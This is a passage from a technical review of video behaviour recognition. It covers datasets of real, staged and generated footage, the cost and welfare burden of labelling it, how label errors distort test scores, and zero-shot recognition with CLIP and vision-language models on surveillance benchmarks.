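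| Collection | Year | Size | Behaviours or events | Source | Real or acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics-400 | 2017 | 306,245 clips | 400 | YouTube | Mostly real |
| Kinetics-700-2020 | 2020 | 647,907 clips | 700 | YouTube | Mostly real |
| UCF-Crime | 2018 | 1,900 videos, 128 hours | 13 | Security video on YouTube and LiveLeak | Real |
| XD-Violence | 2020 | 4,754 videos, 217 hours | 6 | Films and YouTube | Both |
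| CCTV-Anomaly | 2026 | 14,133 videos, 234 hours | 10 | Older datasets and new surveillance video | Real |
| NTU RGB+D | 2016 | Over 56,000 clips | 60 | 40 performers | Acted |
| NTU RGB+D 120 | 2019 | Over 114,000 clips | 120 | 106 performers | Acted |
| MEVA | 2020 | Over 9,300 hours, 144 labelled | 37 | About 100 hired actors | Acted, with unscripted periods |
| Ego4D | 2021 | 3,670 hours | No fixed list | 931 volunteers | Mostly real |
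| GTA-Crime | 2025 | 532 videos | 2 | Video game | Generated |
| OmniFall, synthetic part | 2025 | 12,000 videos, 17 hours | 16 | AI video generator | Generated |
| AnomalyCraft-700K | 2026 | 40,100 videos | 29 | AI video generator | Generated |

### Training on staged or generated video, testing on real video

Schneider and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether such footage can replace the real thing. They trained a network, VideoMAE, on staged or generated falls and then tested it on real accidents from Oops!, an older collection of videos in which something goes wrong. They scored it by F1, which combines precision and recall:

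F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The network scored a perfect 100 on staged falls from Le2i, a small staged dataset, when trained on that dataset, but only 58.8 on real falls. When trained on UP-Fall, another staged dataset, it scored 72.9 on staged falls and 16.9 on real ones, and detected fewer than one real fall in ten. A developer who tested only on staged falls would not have seen these drops.

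More varied training footage helped. The table shows scores on the real accidents for detecting the fall and for recognising that someone is still on the ground afterwards.

| Training footage | Falling | On the ground after a fall |
|---|---|---|
| CMDFall, the largest staged dataset | 52.3 | 16.6 |
| All eight staged datasets | 61.2 | 39.4 |
| Generated video only | 64.2 | 42.3 |
| Staged and generated | 65.6 | 41.0 |
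| Staged, generated and some real accidents | 76.0 | 53.6 |

Generated video alone did better than eight staged datasets together, a strong result for a method that needs no performers. One reason is that people in the staged recordings get up straight away, whereas Schneider and colleagues generated scenes in which people stay down. Adding 12,000 generated videos to the staged data raised the score by four points, but the largest gain in the lower rows came from real accidents. Fewer than 100 of these videos, about a tenth of the 818, were used for training, and they improved the score by about ten points. Part of that gain may reflect the style of the Oops! videos, since the test clips came from the same collection.

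The evidence on violence is more mixed. Kim and colleagues trained five detectors on real videos from UCF-Crime, first without and then with their game footage, and tested them on real videos both times. They measured AUC, the chance that a random frame from an incident gets a higher score than a random ordinary frame, which is 50% for guessing. Adding the game clips unchanged lowered the AUC of three detectors, one from 86.0% to 81.4%, and raised that of the other two. They then trained a small network to convert the numerical features of game clips until a second network often failed to distinguish them from those of real clips. With this adaptation, all five detectors improved on their original AUC, by between 0.4 and 3.5 percentage points.

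These gains are small, and the test had only 56 videos. It also did not measure recognition of stabbings, because UCF-Crime has no stabbing category. Kim and colleagues matched their stabbing videos to the dataset's fighting category, which had five videos in the test.

Hashimoto, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PA-VAD*, went further and trained a detector without footage of any real incidents. Their program takes ordinary footage and picks a still image suited to the incident, such as a street for a road accident. A vision-language model describes how the incident might look there, and a video generator animates the image to match. They used 260 generated clips for the 13 categories of UCF-Crime. People in the generated clips moved too much, and a detector trained on the clips relied on large movements, so the team added a correction.

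Tested on real video, the detector reached an AUC of 95.1% on XD-Violence and 98.2% on ShanghaiTech, a campus dataset whose incidents include cycling and skateboarding. These scores were 0.9 and 0.6 points higher than those of the best comparable detectors trained on real incidents. On UCF-Crime it reached 82.5%, but Hashimoto and colleagues report a lead there only over detectors trained solely on ordinary footage. AUC pools all kinds of incident, so a detector can score well while missing most of the shoplifting. Still, few people would have expected such high scores from 260 artificial clips. Most developers who have some real incidents will probably combine them with generated clips, as *GV-VAD* (2025) does, with an adjustable weight on the generated ones.

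### Whether the shortage is easing

Larger datasets and generated video arguably make footage of rare behaviour less scarce. CCTV-Anomaly has more than seven times as many videos as UCF-Crime, and it has 100 test videos for each kind of event, whereas UCF-Crime has only five for fights. Kim and colleagues' program generates a frame in about a second, so one computer could produce 1,000 videos of stabbings, each 13 seconds long, in four and a half days, while the hypothetical street camera would take 57 years to record 1,000 fights of any kind.

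The amount of real footage has grown less than the number of new collections suggests. CCTV-Anomaly has 234 hours of video, less than double UCF-Crime's 128, and some of it comes from older datasets. *TAU-Bench* (2026) drew 4,448 clips from six existing collections and kept 1,118, including 146 from UBnormal, which is animated. Long and colleagues list another recent dataset that consists of UCF-Crime videos with new descriptions. Better descriptions are useful, but adding up the sizes of these datasets counts some videos more than once.

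Videos of the rarest behaviours remain very scarce. ExtrAnom has 189 videos of harassment and 176 of chain snatching, in which a thief tears a necklace from someone's neck. *An Analysis Focused on Womens Safety* calls this "a huge number of training samples", which suggests how little footage the field usually has. Stalking and kidnapping are rarer still. Schneider and colleagues consider it ethically impractical to collect real falls by elderly people, so even their real test videos are a substitute for the falls that a care home needs to detect.

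Generated clips can fill such gaps in training data, but real examples are still needed to test whether the model works on real footage. Long and colleagues trained one model, Qwen3-4B, on their generated clips and raised its accuracy in naming the kind of incident from 28% to 87%, but they tested it on other generated clips and left real footage to future work. If one fight in 100 involves a knife, collecting 50 knife fights for a test set would take 2.5 million camera-hours at the hypothetical rate of one fight per 500 camera-hours.

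## Labelling the footage and what it costs

People have to watch real footage and note what happens and when. Staged and generated clips come with a rough record of what they show, because somebody planned them, but staged clips still need much of the same work. Annotators labelled only a small part of MEVA, the staged collection that NIST uses in its tests.

### From written instructions to finished labels

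Labelling begins with written instructions. For MEVA, these are in Kitware's manual, and Corona and colleagues kept revising the definitions to cover awkward cases.

Annotators then need practice. *RoboGaze* (2026) presents 914 labelled videos of robots, made by video generators. Its seven annotators spent 49 hours on training, including a trial on 30 clips. In MEVA, discussing the definitions in depth and giving regular feedback made annotators faster and more accurate. Over two months of this, the experts who checked the labels became three times as efficient.

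In the first pass, a MEVA annotator looked for all 37 activities in a five-minute video. For each one found, the annotator marked the start and end times and the first and last positions of everyone involved. Corona and colleagues had tried giving the same video to several annotators in parallel and merging the results. They chose to have one annotator label the video and an expert correct it because they could get through more footage that way.

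Gu and colleagues organised the second opinion differently for AVA, because annotators inevitably miss some actions when they have to look for all 80 at once. Several people proposed actions for each short segment, and annotators then confirmed or rejected each proposal. For more than half of the 80 actions, most of the labels came from the second step. Annotators were most likely to overlook rare actions at first, including kicking, so a developer who pays for only one pass over street footage should expect some kicks to be missed.

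Start and end times need their own labelling procedure. In *HD-EPIC*, Perrett, Darkhalil and colleagues (2025) labelled 59,454 actions, averaging two seconds each, in 41 hours of kitchen video. At least three crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online, marked the start and end of each action. A program compared their answers by overlap, which is the time both workers marked divided by the time either marked. It kept the answer of the worker who agreed best with the others, and merged it with the second-best answer if the two overlapped by more than half. If agreement was too low, up to three more workers marked the action, and if that failed, someone set the times by hand.

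Some systems also need a box around each person in every frame. At 30 frames a second, a ten-second fight between two people would take 600 boxes, so annotators don't draw them all by hand. For MEVA, software filled in the boxes between the first and last positions, crowd workers tightened them, and other crowd workers voted on the result. Rejected boxes went through the process again, and fewer than 5% of the activities were eventually sent to an expert. Gu and colleagues had a person detector draw the boxes first, and annotators added only 5% more.

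People also have to settle disagreements and check the finished labels. *RoboGaze* took 456 hours, of which the two ordinary passes over the clips took only 245. Settling disputes took 49 hours, senior annotators spent 72 hours labelling 180 of the clips three times, and an audit of two automatic methods took 41 hours. In *Towards Video Thinking Test* (2025), a set of questions about videos, writing the main questions and answers took 1,169 hours, and agreeing on them, which needed two people each time, took 1,403.

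To look for missed activities, Corona and colleagues reviewed cases in which a system evaluated in NIST's test had reported, with high confidence, an activity that was not in the labels. In the clips they reviewed, annotators had missed fewer than 0.6% of the activities. This is a very good result, but the method cannot find activities that both the annotators and the systems missed.

### Hours of work per hour of video

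Video costs more to label than still images mainly because it takes longer to view, according to *Much Ado About Time* (Sigurdsson, Russakovsky and colleagues, 2016). A person can take in a photograph in a few hundred milliseconds, but an annotator has to watch a whole video to be sure that nobody in it throws a punch. This affects rare behaviour most, because almost none of the footage contains it.

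Marking when actions start and end takes much longer than naming them. Yoshida, Shibata and colleagues (2024), in *Action-Agnostic Point-Level Supervision for Temporal Action Detection*, timed eight workers on three video collections, assigning videos and methods at random so that no method was favoured by having the quickest workers. Naming the actions in a one-minute video took 0.45 to 1.11 minutes, depending on the collection. Marking every start and end as well took 1.92 to 4.49 minutes, or 3.4 to 4.8 times as long. Yoshida and colleagues warn that these figures are for comparing methods and are not realistic labelling times. The workers were not supposed to rewind by more than a few seconds, and the figures leave out the time they spent checking their own work.

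Full projects have needed far more time than this:

| Project | What annotators recorded | Hours of work per hour of video |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshida and colleagues | Names of actions | 0.5 to 1.1 |
| Yoshida and colleagues | Names, start and end times | 1.9 to 4.5 |
| *RoboGaze* | Labels for robot videos | 24 per pass |
| AVA | Each person's actions, every second | About 42 per annotator |
| Ego4D | Written descriptions, times, objects and more | About 68, all annotators together |

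The AVA figure is based on the times Gu and colleagues report for each segment, 22 seconds to propose actions and 19.7 to check them. A new segment starts every second, and three annotators worked on each clip. If all three did both steps, the total was about 125 hours of work per hour of film, not counting work on the bounding boxes.

Grauman and colleagues report that labelling Ego4D's 3,670 hours of video took more than 250,000 hours of work, or about 68 hours per hour of video. Annotators watched five minutes at a time, summarised it, then watched again, pausing to write a sentence about each thing the camera wearer did. Two people did this for every video, producing about 13 sentences per minute of video. Only parts of the collection received more detailed labels, so those parts must have taken much more work per hour than the average.

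Detailed labelling can be slow even without bounding boxes. For sign language footage, an expert has to write down every sign, and *RAIDAL* (2026) cites two earlier projects that needed about 40 and 80 minutes of work per minute of video.

Labelling fewer frames is the obvious way to cut costs. *The AVA-Kinetics Localized Human Actions Video Dataset* (2020) applied AVA's labels to Kinetics clips but labelled one frame per clip instead of one per second, which is about a tenth of the work for a ten-second clip. The savings can pay for clips of other people in other places, which probably help a network more than nine further labels of the same scene.

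### Asking many questions about one viewing

An annotator who has watched a clip can answer more than one question about it, but may forget things if there are too many. Sigurdsson and colleagues tested how many questions to ask. They used home videos of about 30 seconds and a list of 157 household activities, which they grouped into 52 main questions, such as whether someone is handling a book. Workers watched at double speed. In preliminary tests, the time in seconds for one viewing with Q questions was roughly

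T = 14.1 + 1.15 × Q

Watching took 14.1 seconds, and each question took a little over one second. With a separate viewing for each of the 52 questions, the watching alone would take over 12 minutes.

The main experiment covered 140 videos. When workers answered one question per viewing, all 52 questions took 8.61 minutes per video. This was less than the formula predicts, apparently because workers with a single question hurried. Asking all 52 at once cut the time to 1.10 minutes. Recall, measured here as the share of already known activities that workers reported, fell from 56.3% to 45.0%, while precision rose from 81.0% to 86.4%.

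Lower recall sounds like a poor bargain, but the time saved pays for more workers. If each worker independently finds a share r of the activities, n workers together find

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

With r = 0.45, five workers should find 95% of activities. In a later comparison, five passes with all 52 questions together found 85.3% in 6.3 minutes, while one pass with separate questions found 66.7% in 7.1 minutes. The shortfall from 95% suggests that workers tend to miss the same activities, so a fourth or fifth worker adds less than the formula predicts. Precision fell from 83.8% after three passes to 81.2% after five, because an activity counted if any one worker reported it.

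The advantage of asking about every activity at once grew with the length of the video. For videos of 40 to 60 seconds and 4.4 minutes of labelling work, this method found 62.7% of the activities, compared with 37.4% for asking five questions at a time. Surveillance recordings are much longer, so a developer who wants labels for fighting, falling and theft should ask about all three in the same viewing.

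Sigurdsson and colleagues also noticed that workers became uneasy when every answer was "no", and suspected that this led them to report activities that weren't there. Annotators who search street footage for fights will answer "no" nearly all the time. In a version with few questions per viewing, the team added questions whose answer they knew to be "yes", until about a third of the answers were positive. Recall rose from 53.2% to 57.9%, precision rose slightly, and the work went faster. Forcing workers to answer "yes" or "no" to every question lowered both recall and precision.

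### What drives the bill

Suppose that a developer has 100 hours of video, each hour takes 10 hours to label, three annotators label everything, and each earns $15 an hour. These numbers are invented. The cost is

100 × 10 × 3 × $15 = $45,000

For 30-second clips, that is $3.75 each. *Video Understanding* (2026) puts the cost of labelling QVHighlights, a dataset for finding moments in a video that match a written query, at about $16,000 for 10,000 videos, or $1.60 each.

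The next table changes one thing at a time. It assumes that the original 10 hours include marking start and end times and that annotators answer all questions in one viewing.

| Change | Total cost |
|---|---|
| None | $45,000 |
| One annotator instead of three | $15,000 |
| Pay of $9.60 an hour, as in Sigurdsson and colleagues | $28,800 |
| Names only, at the ratios of Yoshida and colleagues | $9,000 to $13,000 |
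| Training, disputes and senior labelling added, in the proportions of *RoboGaze* | $76,000 |
| 24 hours of work per hour of video, as for *RoboGaze* | $108,000 |
| 42 hours of work per hour of video, as for AVA | $189,000 |
| 52 separate viewings instead of one, at the ratio of Sigurdsson and colleagues | $352,000 |

The number of annotators changes the bill by a factor of three, and their pay changes it by a factor of less than two. The detail of the labels changes it by a factor of 14 or more, from at most $13,000 for names to $189,000 for AVA's labels. It therefore makes sense for developers who want to save money to ask whether they need start times and boxes before they cut wages or drop the second annotator. *GAZE* (2025) also saved 28 to 32% of the human time by having a model label the video first. A similar saving would take about $13,500 off the original bill.

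Labelling cost rises in direct proportion to the amount of video, and most of the video may be useless. At the hypothetical rate of one fight every 500 hours, 100 hours taken at random from a street camera would probably contain no fight, but the developer would still pay $45,000 to label them. The budget makes sense only if somebody has already picked out the hours likely to contain a fight.

### Footage that has to stay inside

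Sigurdsson and colleagues recruited 674 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They could show these workers the videos because the people in them had filmed themselves for the dataset. A police force can hardly show a recording of an arrest to strangers online.

Chen and colleagues therefore labelled the Los Angeles police videos themselves. They assigned one of 14 activities to every frame of 15.25 hours of video, and extracted the motion data on a computer not connected to a network. For *Visual Timelines of Police Encounters in Body-Worn Camera Footage* (2026), Srbinovska, Martin and colleagues worked with the police in Rochester, New York, and built a labelling tool that runs in a secure environment. They divided 2.19 hours of video into 783 ten-second windows. Labelling by hand took so much work that they labelled only 428 of them, whereas a commercial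 project with crowd workers could finish two hours of video in a day.

Security rules make labelling more expensive and slower, because vetted staff earn more than crowd workers and there are few of them. At a hypothetical $45 an hour, labelling the 100 hours of footage would cost $135,000 instead of $45,000. The work takes 3,000 hours, which is nearly two years of full-time work for one person, whereas a hundred crowd workers could do it in a week. Some labelling software, such as CVAT-BWV, runs on a police department's own computers, so the department doesn't have to upload anything. This solves the security problem but doesn't reduce the hours of labour.

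### The people who do the labelling

Much of this work is paid by the task. Sigurdsson and colleagues paid $0.40 for a task of about two and a half minutes, and accepted only workers in the United States who had completed at least 1,000 earlier tasks with an approval rate of 98%. They approved all work unless it was clearly malicious, but barred people who did it badly from further tasks. Under such rules, a few rejections can shut a worker out of later jobs, so workers have good reason to give the answer they think the client expects. The workers rated their enjoyment of the task between 5.0 and 5.3 out of 7, though the footage showed household activities such as people tidying their kitchens.

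The best-known evidence that watching assaults causes harm comes from content moderators, who review posts for social media companies. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by moderators in the United States who said that the work had damaged their mental health. Annotators may have it worse in one respect, because a moderator can stop once it is clear that a video breaks the rules, while an annotator who marks times and boxes has to go through the whole attack, often more than once.

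A thousand fights of 30 seconds each make up only 8.3 hours of video. If each annotator needs 10 hours to label one hour of video, three annotators are exposed to the fights for a total of 250 hours. Adding a fourth annotator to improve the labels adds another 83 hours.

Developers can reduce this burden by keeping shifts short, mixing violent clips with ordinary ones and letting annotators skip a clip without losing pay. Paying per clip undermines all of these measures because annotators earn less when they take a break. Turning off the sound would spare annotators the screaming, and it suits a system that will receive silent video. Blurring the picture is riskier because it can hide the movement the annotator has to judge.

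### How label errors distort test results

Developers usually treat the labels in a test set as correct, so an annotator's mistake counts against the system. The effect is largest for rare behaviours. Suppose 20 of 1,000 test clips show a fight, and annotators find all 20 but also mislabel 1% of the other clips as fights. The test set then contains about 30 clips labelled as fights, 10 of them wrongly. A perfect system detects only the 20 real fights, so its measured recall is 67%. A worse system that has learned to make the annotators' mistakes would score higher.

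Missing labels lower a system's measured precision, because correct detections count as errors when the label is absent. The household videos that Sigurdsson and colleagues used originally had an average of 3.7 activity labels each. After the team had 1,815 of them labelled more fully, the average was 9.0. Measured against the original labels, a system that correctly reported all nine activities would have a precision of about 41%.

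Errors in the boxes affect systems that follow people from frame to frame. *Temporally Consistent Dynamic Scene Graphs* (2024) reports that one person in MEVA often has several identity numbers within the same video. A system that correctly tracks somebody through a crowd can therefore appear to have made a mistake. The researchers relabelled 188 of the videos before testing on them.

Vague boundaries make scores for short actions less reliable than scores for long ones, even when no annotator has made a mistake. Suppose one annotator marks a shove from second 14 to second 16 and another marks it from second 15 to second 17. The two labels share one second out of three, an overlap of 0.33. Many tests count a detection as correct only if the overlap is at least 0.5, so a system that copied the first annotator exactly would fail against the second. For a 20-second fight, the same one-second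 difference gives an overlap of 0.90. Sigurdsson and colleagues required an overlap of only 0.1 when they compared workers' times, and agreement was still just 82.8%.

Gu and colleagues asked annotators whether an action was taking place at one moment in each second of footage, which locates its start and end to within about half a second without annotators having to mark them. Fixed windows, such as the ten-second ones used in Rochester, also spare annotators from marking times, but 14.3% of the labelled windows contained a change of scene or activity, so no single label fitted. Another 19% were too dark, blurred or obstructed for annotators to tell where the officer was. Annotators could mark such windows as unclear, which is better than making them guess.

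Srbinovska and colleagues reported accuracy only for windows in which the level of activity did not change. Their most accurate model classified the level correctly in 88.3% of these, but about 81% of all labelled windows were routine, and none of their models detected any foot pursuits. A system in daily use would also have to handle the windows they left out, including those in which an officer starts to run.

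## Recognising behaviour from a text description without labelled examples

Labelling is expensive, but the web already contains billions of images paired with text that loosely serves as a label. Someone who posts a photo of a boxing match or a toddler's first steps, for example, usually writes a few words beside it. A vision-language model learns from these pairs, so a developer can describe a behaviour in a sentence instead of collecting a thousand clips of it.

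If recognising behaviour from a text description works well enough, nobody has to stage thefts or spend weeks watching footage of assaults to produce labelled examples. Benschop, Meo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluation of Vision-LLMs in Surveillance Video* that their system needs only a new text label to cover a new kind of incident.

Web text also contains verbs, whereas older labelled image collections mostly name objects. This may be why the vision-language model CLIP recognised actions well from the start. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) compared CLIP with a classifier trained on labelled clips that relied on an older image network. CLIP used no labelled clips but scored 14.5 percentage points higher on Kinetics-700 and 7.7 points higher on UCF-101, a collection of YouTube clips of 101 actions.

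### Learning from captions

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million images from the web and the text that accompanied them. One of its two networks converts an image into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and the other converts a sentence into an embedding of the same length. The image and text embeddings are unrelated at first. Contrastive training aligns them by making the embeddings of matching images and text more similar and those of mismatched pairs less similar.

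Each training step uses a batch of N image-text pairs, with N = 32,768 for CLIP. The networks compute an embedding for every image and every text, and the program scales each embedding to length 1. To compare image i with text j, the program multiplies their embeddings number by number and adds up the products. The sum is their similarity, sᵢⱼ, which is 1 for identical embeddings and near 0 for unrelated ones. A CLIP batch yields about a billion similarities, of which only 32,768 belong to real pairs.

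For each image, the program treats the N texts as a list of possible answers with one correct entry. The error for image i is

L(image i) = −ln [ exp(a × sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(a × sᵢⱼ) ]

The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right text, so this is the −ln p of ordinary supervised training, with captions in place of behaviour names. The number a is a scale that makes small differences in similarity count. The program adjusts it along with the weights, and Radford and colleagues capped it at 100. The error for text i compares that text with all the images:

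L(text i) = −ln [ exp(a × sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(a × sⱼᵢ) ]

The loss is the average of all 2N errors. If the networks gave every text the same probability, p would be 1/32,768 and the error about 10.4. To lower the loss, the networks have to learn to detect whatever in the picture predicts the words, including what people are doing.

Nobody checks whether the training captions describe their pictures. A photo of a brawl captioned "What a night!" teaches the model little about brawls. If a batch contains two photos of sprinters, the loss treats each photo's caption as wrong for the other, even if it fits both. These errors matter less with 400 million pairs than they would in a small labelled dataset. However, people choose which pictures to post and describe, and few of those pictures show the overhead view of a station's ceiling camera.

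### Comparing a clip with sentences

To use the trained model, a developer writes one sentence for each behaviour. The program computes the similarity s between the clip's embedding and each sentence's embedding, then converts the similarities into probabilities:

P(sentence k) = exp(a × sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(a × sⱼ)

As an invented example, suppose the similarities are 0.28 for "two people fighting", 0.25 for "two people hugging" and 0.22 for "two people walking". With a = 100, the exponents are 28, 25 and 22. Dividing each exponential by exp(28) leaves 1, 0.050 and 0.0025, so the probabilities are about 95%, 5% and 0.2%. With a = 1, they would be nearly equal, at about 34%, 33% and 32%.

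The 95% compares the fighting sentence only with the other sentences on the list, so it is not the chance that a fight is taking place. An empty street might produce similarities of 0.18, 0.15 and 0.12, and the formula would again give 95% for fighting, because it depends only on the differences between them. In the original example, adding "friends play-fighting" with a similarity of 0.29 would lower the figure for fighting to about 27%. A usable list therefore needs sentences for harmless behaviour that looks similar and for nothing happening.

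### From still images to video

CLIP learned from still images, and Radford and colleagues gave it only the middle frame of each video. The obvious improvement is to embed several frames and average the embeddings. This takes little extra compute and no further training, but the average doesn't depend on the order of the frames. A video of someone putting a bottle back on a shelf therefore gets nearly the same embedding as a video of someone taking it, if one movement is roughly the reverse of the other.

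Developers can add motion by fine-tuning CLIP on labelled video, usually Kinetics-400, as X-CLIP and ViFi-CLIP do, or by repeating the contrastive training with videos and text. *Are Visual-Language Models Effective in Action Recognition?* (Ali, Yang and Brémond, 2024) reports that ViCLIP used the second method, with 7 million web videos and machine-written captions. *Action100M* (2026), which introduces a large collection of annotated action videos, trained a model first on single frames, then on eight frames at a time and finally on 32. Zero-shot accuracy jumped when video training began, and the paper concludes that images alone are insufficient for recognising actions.

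### Models that answer questions about a clip

Newer systems often have a language model answer a question about the clip instead of comparing embeddings. *Zero-Shot Action Recognition in Surveillance Videos* (Pereira, Lopes and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual design. An image network, often CLIP's, converts the frames into embeddings, and a small additional layer translates these into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the frames and the question together and generates an answer. A developer can ask which of eleven crimes the video shows, or explain what counts as a robbery in more detail than would easily fit into a sentence for CLIP.

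These models can miss brief events because they process a limited number of frames. VideoLLaMA2, which Pereira and colleagues tested, takes 16 evenly spaced frames by default. Videos in UCF-Crime average about four minutes, so the model receives about one frame every 15 seconds and can miss a thief snatching a bag. Pereira and colleagues therefore also tried sampling more frames and using the language model to select only the parts most relevant to the question.

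Sampling more video frames doesn't always improve accuracy. In *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?*, Agarwal, Tsaftaris and colleagues (2026) raised the sampling rate for Qwen2.5-VL from one frame per second to 25. Accuracy improved up to about five frames per second, then declined, eventually falling below its level at one frame per second. They attribute the decline to near-identical frames that dilute the few informative ones.

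### Captioning first, judging afterwards

A different design splits the work between two models. LAVAD, which Zanella and colleagues introduced in 2024, was the first to do this for anomaly detection without any training. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Reasoning Framework for Holistic Zero-Shot Video Anomaly Analysis*, write its core as

sᵢ = LLM(instruction + VLM(cᵢ, caption request))

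Here cᵢ is a short clip around frame i. The vision-language model (VLM) describes the clip in words, and the language model (LLM) scores how abnormal the description sounds, from 0 to 1. The prompt assigns the LLM the role of law enforcement (*Sparse Reasoning is Enough*, 2025). LAVAD also cleans up the captions and summarises those from neighbouring moments before scoring, then adjusts the scores.

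An operator can read the captions to see what led to an alert, which a single number wouldn't show. But the language model receives only the captions, not the video, so it cannot correct errors in them. *An Analysis Focused on Womens Safety* gives an example in which a model described a chain snatching as a man and a woman hitting each other with a stick.

LAVAD is also slow. *Geometry-Aware Semantic Reasoning for Training Free Video Anomaly Detection* (2026) measured a processing time of 2.03 seconds per frame for LAVAD and 1.69 for its own method, which adds sound. On the same hardware, both would fall behind a single live camera even at one frame per second. *Sparse Reasoning is Enough* reduces the work by reusing scores from similar earlier frames and calling the large model only for unfamiliar ones. *EventVAD* (2025) first divides the video into events, so a mistake in one part is less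 likely to spread through a long recording.

Lin and colleagues' system scores a video a second time when the first result is uncertain. It finds the most suspicious stretch and prompts a vision-language model for a few phrases about what might be wrong there, such as "physical altercation". If the average score of that stretch is close to 0.5, the model scores the video again with these phrases in its instructions. On UCF-Crime, prompting a vision-language model directly gave an AUC of 77.7%. Extra reasoning on every video didn't help (77.4%), but restricting it to the uncertain ones raised the AUC to 84.3%. The phrases worked slightly better than the true category names, probably because "physical altercation" describes what to look for more clearly than "arrest" does.

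### How close zero-shot systems come to trained ones

The gap between zero-shot and trained systems depends heavily on the test and the measure. In the table, accuracy is the share of clips the system labels correctly. AUC measures only whether abnormal moments score higher than ordinary ones.

| Test | Measure | Best zero-shot result | Best trained result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-101, CLIP in 2021 | Accuracy | 80.3% | 98.7% |
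| UCF-Crime | AUC | 84.3% | 89.0% |
| MSAD, surveillance video | AUC | 86.0% | 87.3% |
| XD-Violence | AUC | 91.3% | 88.3% |
| XD-Violence | Average precision | 68.1% | 87.7% |

The first row is from Radford and colleagues, and the others compare the methods that Lin and colleagues list. For UCF-101, part of the gap came from CLIP's text descriptions rather than its image embeddings. When Radford and colleagues kept the embeddings but trained a simple classifier on labelled clips, accuracy rose to 92.0%.

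Zero-shot accuracy on UCF-101 has barely changed since CLIP reached 80.3%. *Motion-Guided Semantic Alignment with Negative Prompts for Zero-Shot Video Action Recognition* (2026) reports 82.2%, though with a smaller image network than CLIP used for that result. It also reports 72.4% on the Kinetics-600 actions that are not in Kinetics-400, and 55.2% on HMDB-51, a set of about 7,000 clips of 51 actions from films and the web. Networks trained on labelled examples had passed 85% on HMDB-51 by 2020.

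In the two rows for XD-Violence, the zero-shot system leads by three points on AUC but trails by almost 20 points on average precision. The AUC lead is only over the few trained methods that report that measure, and those methods are weak. Average precision summarises precision at every alert threshold, and it drops sharply when ordinary scenes are among the highest scores. It is the more relevant figure for a control room that has to follow up every alert.

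Identifying the type of crime is much harder than noticing that something is wrong. In 2024, Pereira and colleagues asked the 7-billion-parameter version of VideoLLaMA2 to choose among 11 kinds of crime in UCF-Crime. It was right for 42.6% of the videos, compared with 24.3% for CLIP and 9% for guessing. Sampling frames selectively raised this to 44.6%, the figure that researchers usually quote. But that was the best of seven settings, four of which did worse than the default, so the gain may be luck. The model confused burglary, stealing and robbery with one another. It also confused fighting with assault, which this dataset distinguishes by whether the victim fights back.

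Results since then are somewhat better. Domingos, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Anomaly Thoughts with Large Vision-Language Models*, tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on all 13 categories and obtained an F1 score of 48.3% by asking directly. Telling the model to reason step by step lowered the score to 34.4%, and more elaborate reasoning schemes did little better or worse. They attribute this to a bias towards normality, in which the model produces more innocent explanations as it reasons more about the setting and the people.

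*Guided Zero-Shot Anomaly Explanation for Anonymized Crowd Video Monitoring* (2026) reports an F1 score of 94.7% for CLIP models on UCF-Crime, but counts an answer as correct if the right category is among the model's top five. Five random guesses from the 13 categories would include the right one 38% of the time. A list of five categories could help someone search an archive, but not an officer who needs to know whether to expect a burglary or a shooting. Arson and shooting remained hard to recognise even with five guesses.

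Poor picture quality explains some of these failures. When Domingos and colleagues compiled sharper videos, partly from UCF-Crime, the F1 score for telling crime from normal footage rose from 40.3% to 78.9%. The score for naming the crime did not improve (48.1%). *No Need For Real Anomaly* (2026) also attributes its result on UCF-Crime to low resolution. Its method had an AUC of 82.2% on that dataset, below that of methods trained with weak labels, but reached 90.6% on XD-Violence.

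Zero-shot systems do best when the question is simple. Benschop and colleagues had four small open models describe videos from RWF-2000, a collection of real fights and ordinary scenes. A separate text classifier then decided which label each description supported. Using no labelled fights, these systems were 82% to 86% accurate. The false alarm rate ranged from 8.5% for VideoLLaMA-3 to 24.5% for Qwen2.5-VL. In a set of 1,000 clips containing 20 fights, these rates would mean 83 to 240 false alarms, so at least four in five alerts would be wrong even if the system detected every fight.

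Blurring faces, which some operators do for privacy, reduced accuracy by another 2 to 5 points and increased false alarms for all four models. This is surprising because a punch doesn't depend on the face. The models may use facial expressions, or the blur itself may make them more likely to label a clip suspicious.

### How wording changes the answer

When a developer replaces labelled clips with text descriptions, small changes in wording can matter more than the choice of model. Tang and Jacob (2025), in *Language as a Label*, showed this with 285 photographs of people sitting, standing, or walking or running. They varied only the text, trying a plain label, a short description of the action, and a description of the body, such as "hips and knees bent at right angles".

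| Model | Plain label | Description of the action | Description of the body |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaCLIP 2 | 68.8% | 55.1% | 56.5% |
| OpenCLIP | 71.2% | 52.6% | 62.8% |
| SigLIP | 36.5% | 31.6% | 31.2% |

The more careful description made all three models worse. Tang and Jacob attribute this to web captions rarely mentioning the angle of a knee, which makes a plain label closer to what the models learned from. An annotator would probably find the longer descriptions clearer, so a good labelling manual won't necessarily provide good prompts. However, when SigLIP only had to separate sitting from walking or running, the description of the body raised its F1 score for walking or running from 0.36 to 0.57.

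Mahanta and Bhatia (2025), in *Leveraging Vision-Language Pre-training for Human Activity Recognition in Still Images*, had earlier used a set of photographs of the same size and composition. Fine-tuning CLIP on labelled examples gave 76% accuracy, about five points more than OpenCLIP achieved with a plain label as its prompt and no fine-tuning. A network trained from random weights reached 41%. With so little data, giving a pretrained model a text prompt worked far better than training a new network on the labels alone. The comparison with the fine-tuned model is rough because its test set had about 29 photographs, so a single photograph changes its score by over three points.

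Mahanta and Bhatia also trained a small network using only CLIP's similarities between each photograph and the three labels. It reached 36%, little better than guessing. Tang and Jacob's results suggest that the similarities probably contained the necessary information, but values such as 0.28 and 0.25 are too close for a network to separate easily unless they are multiplied by a large factor, such as the 100 that CLIP uses.

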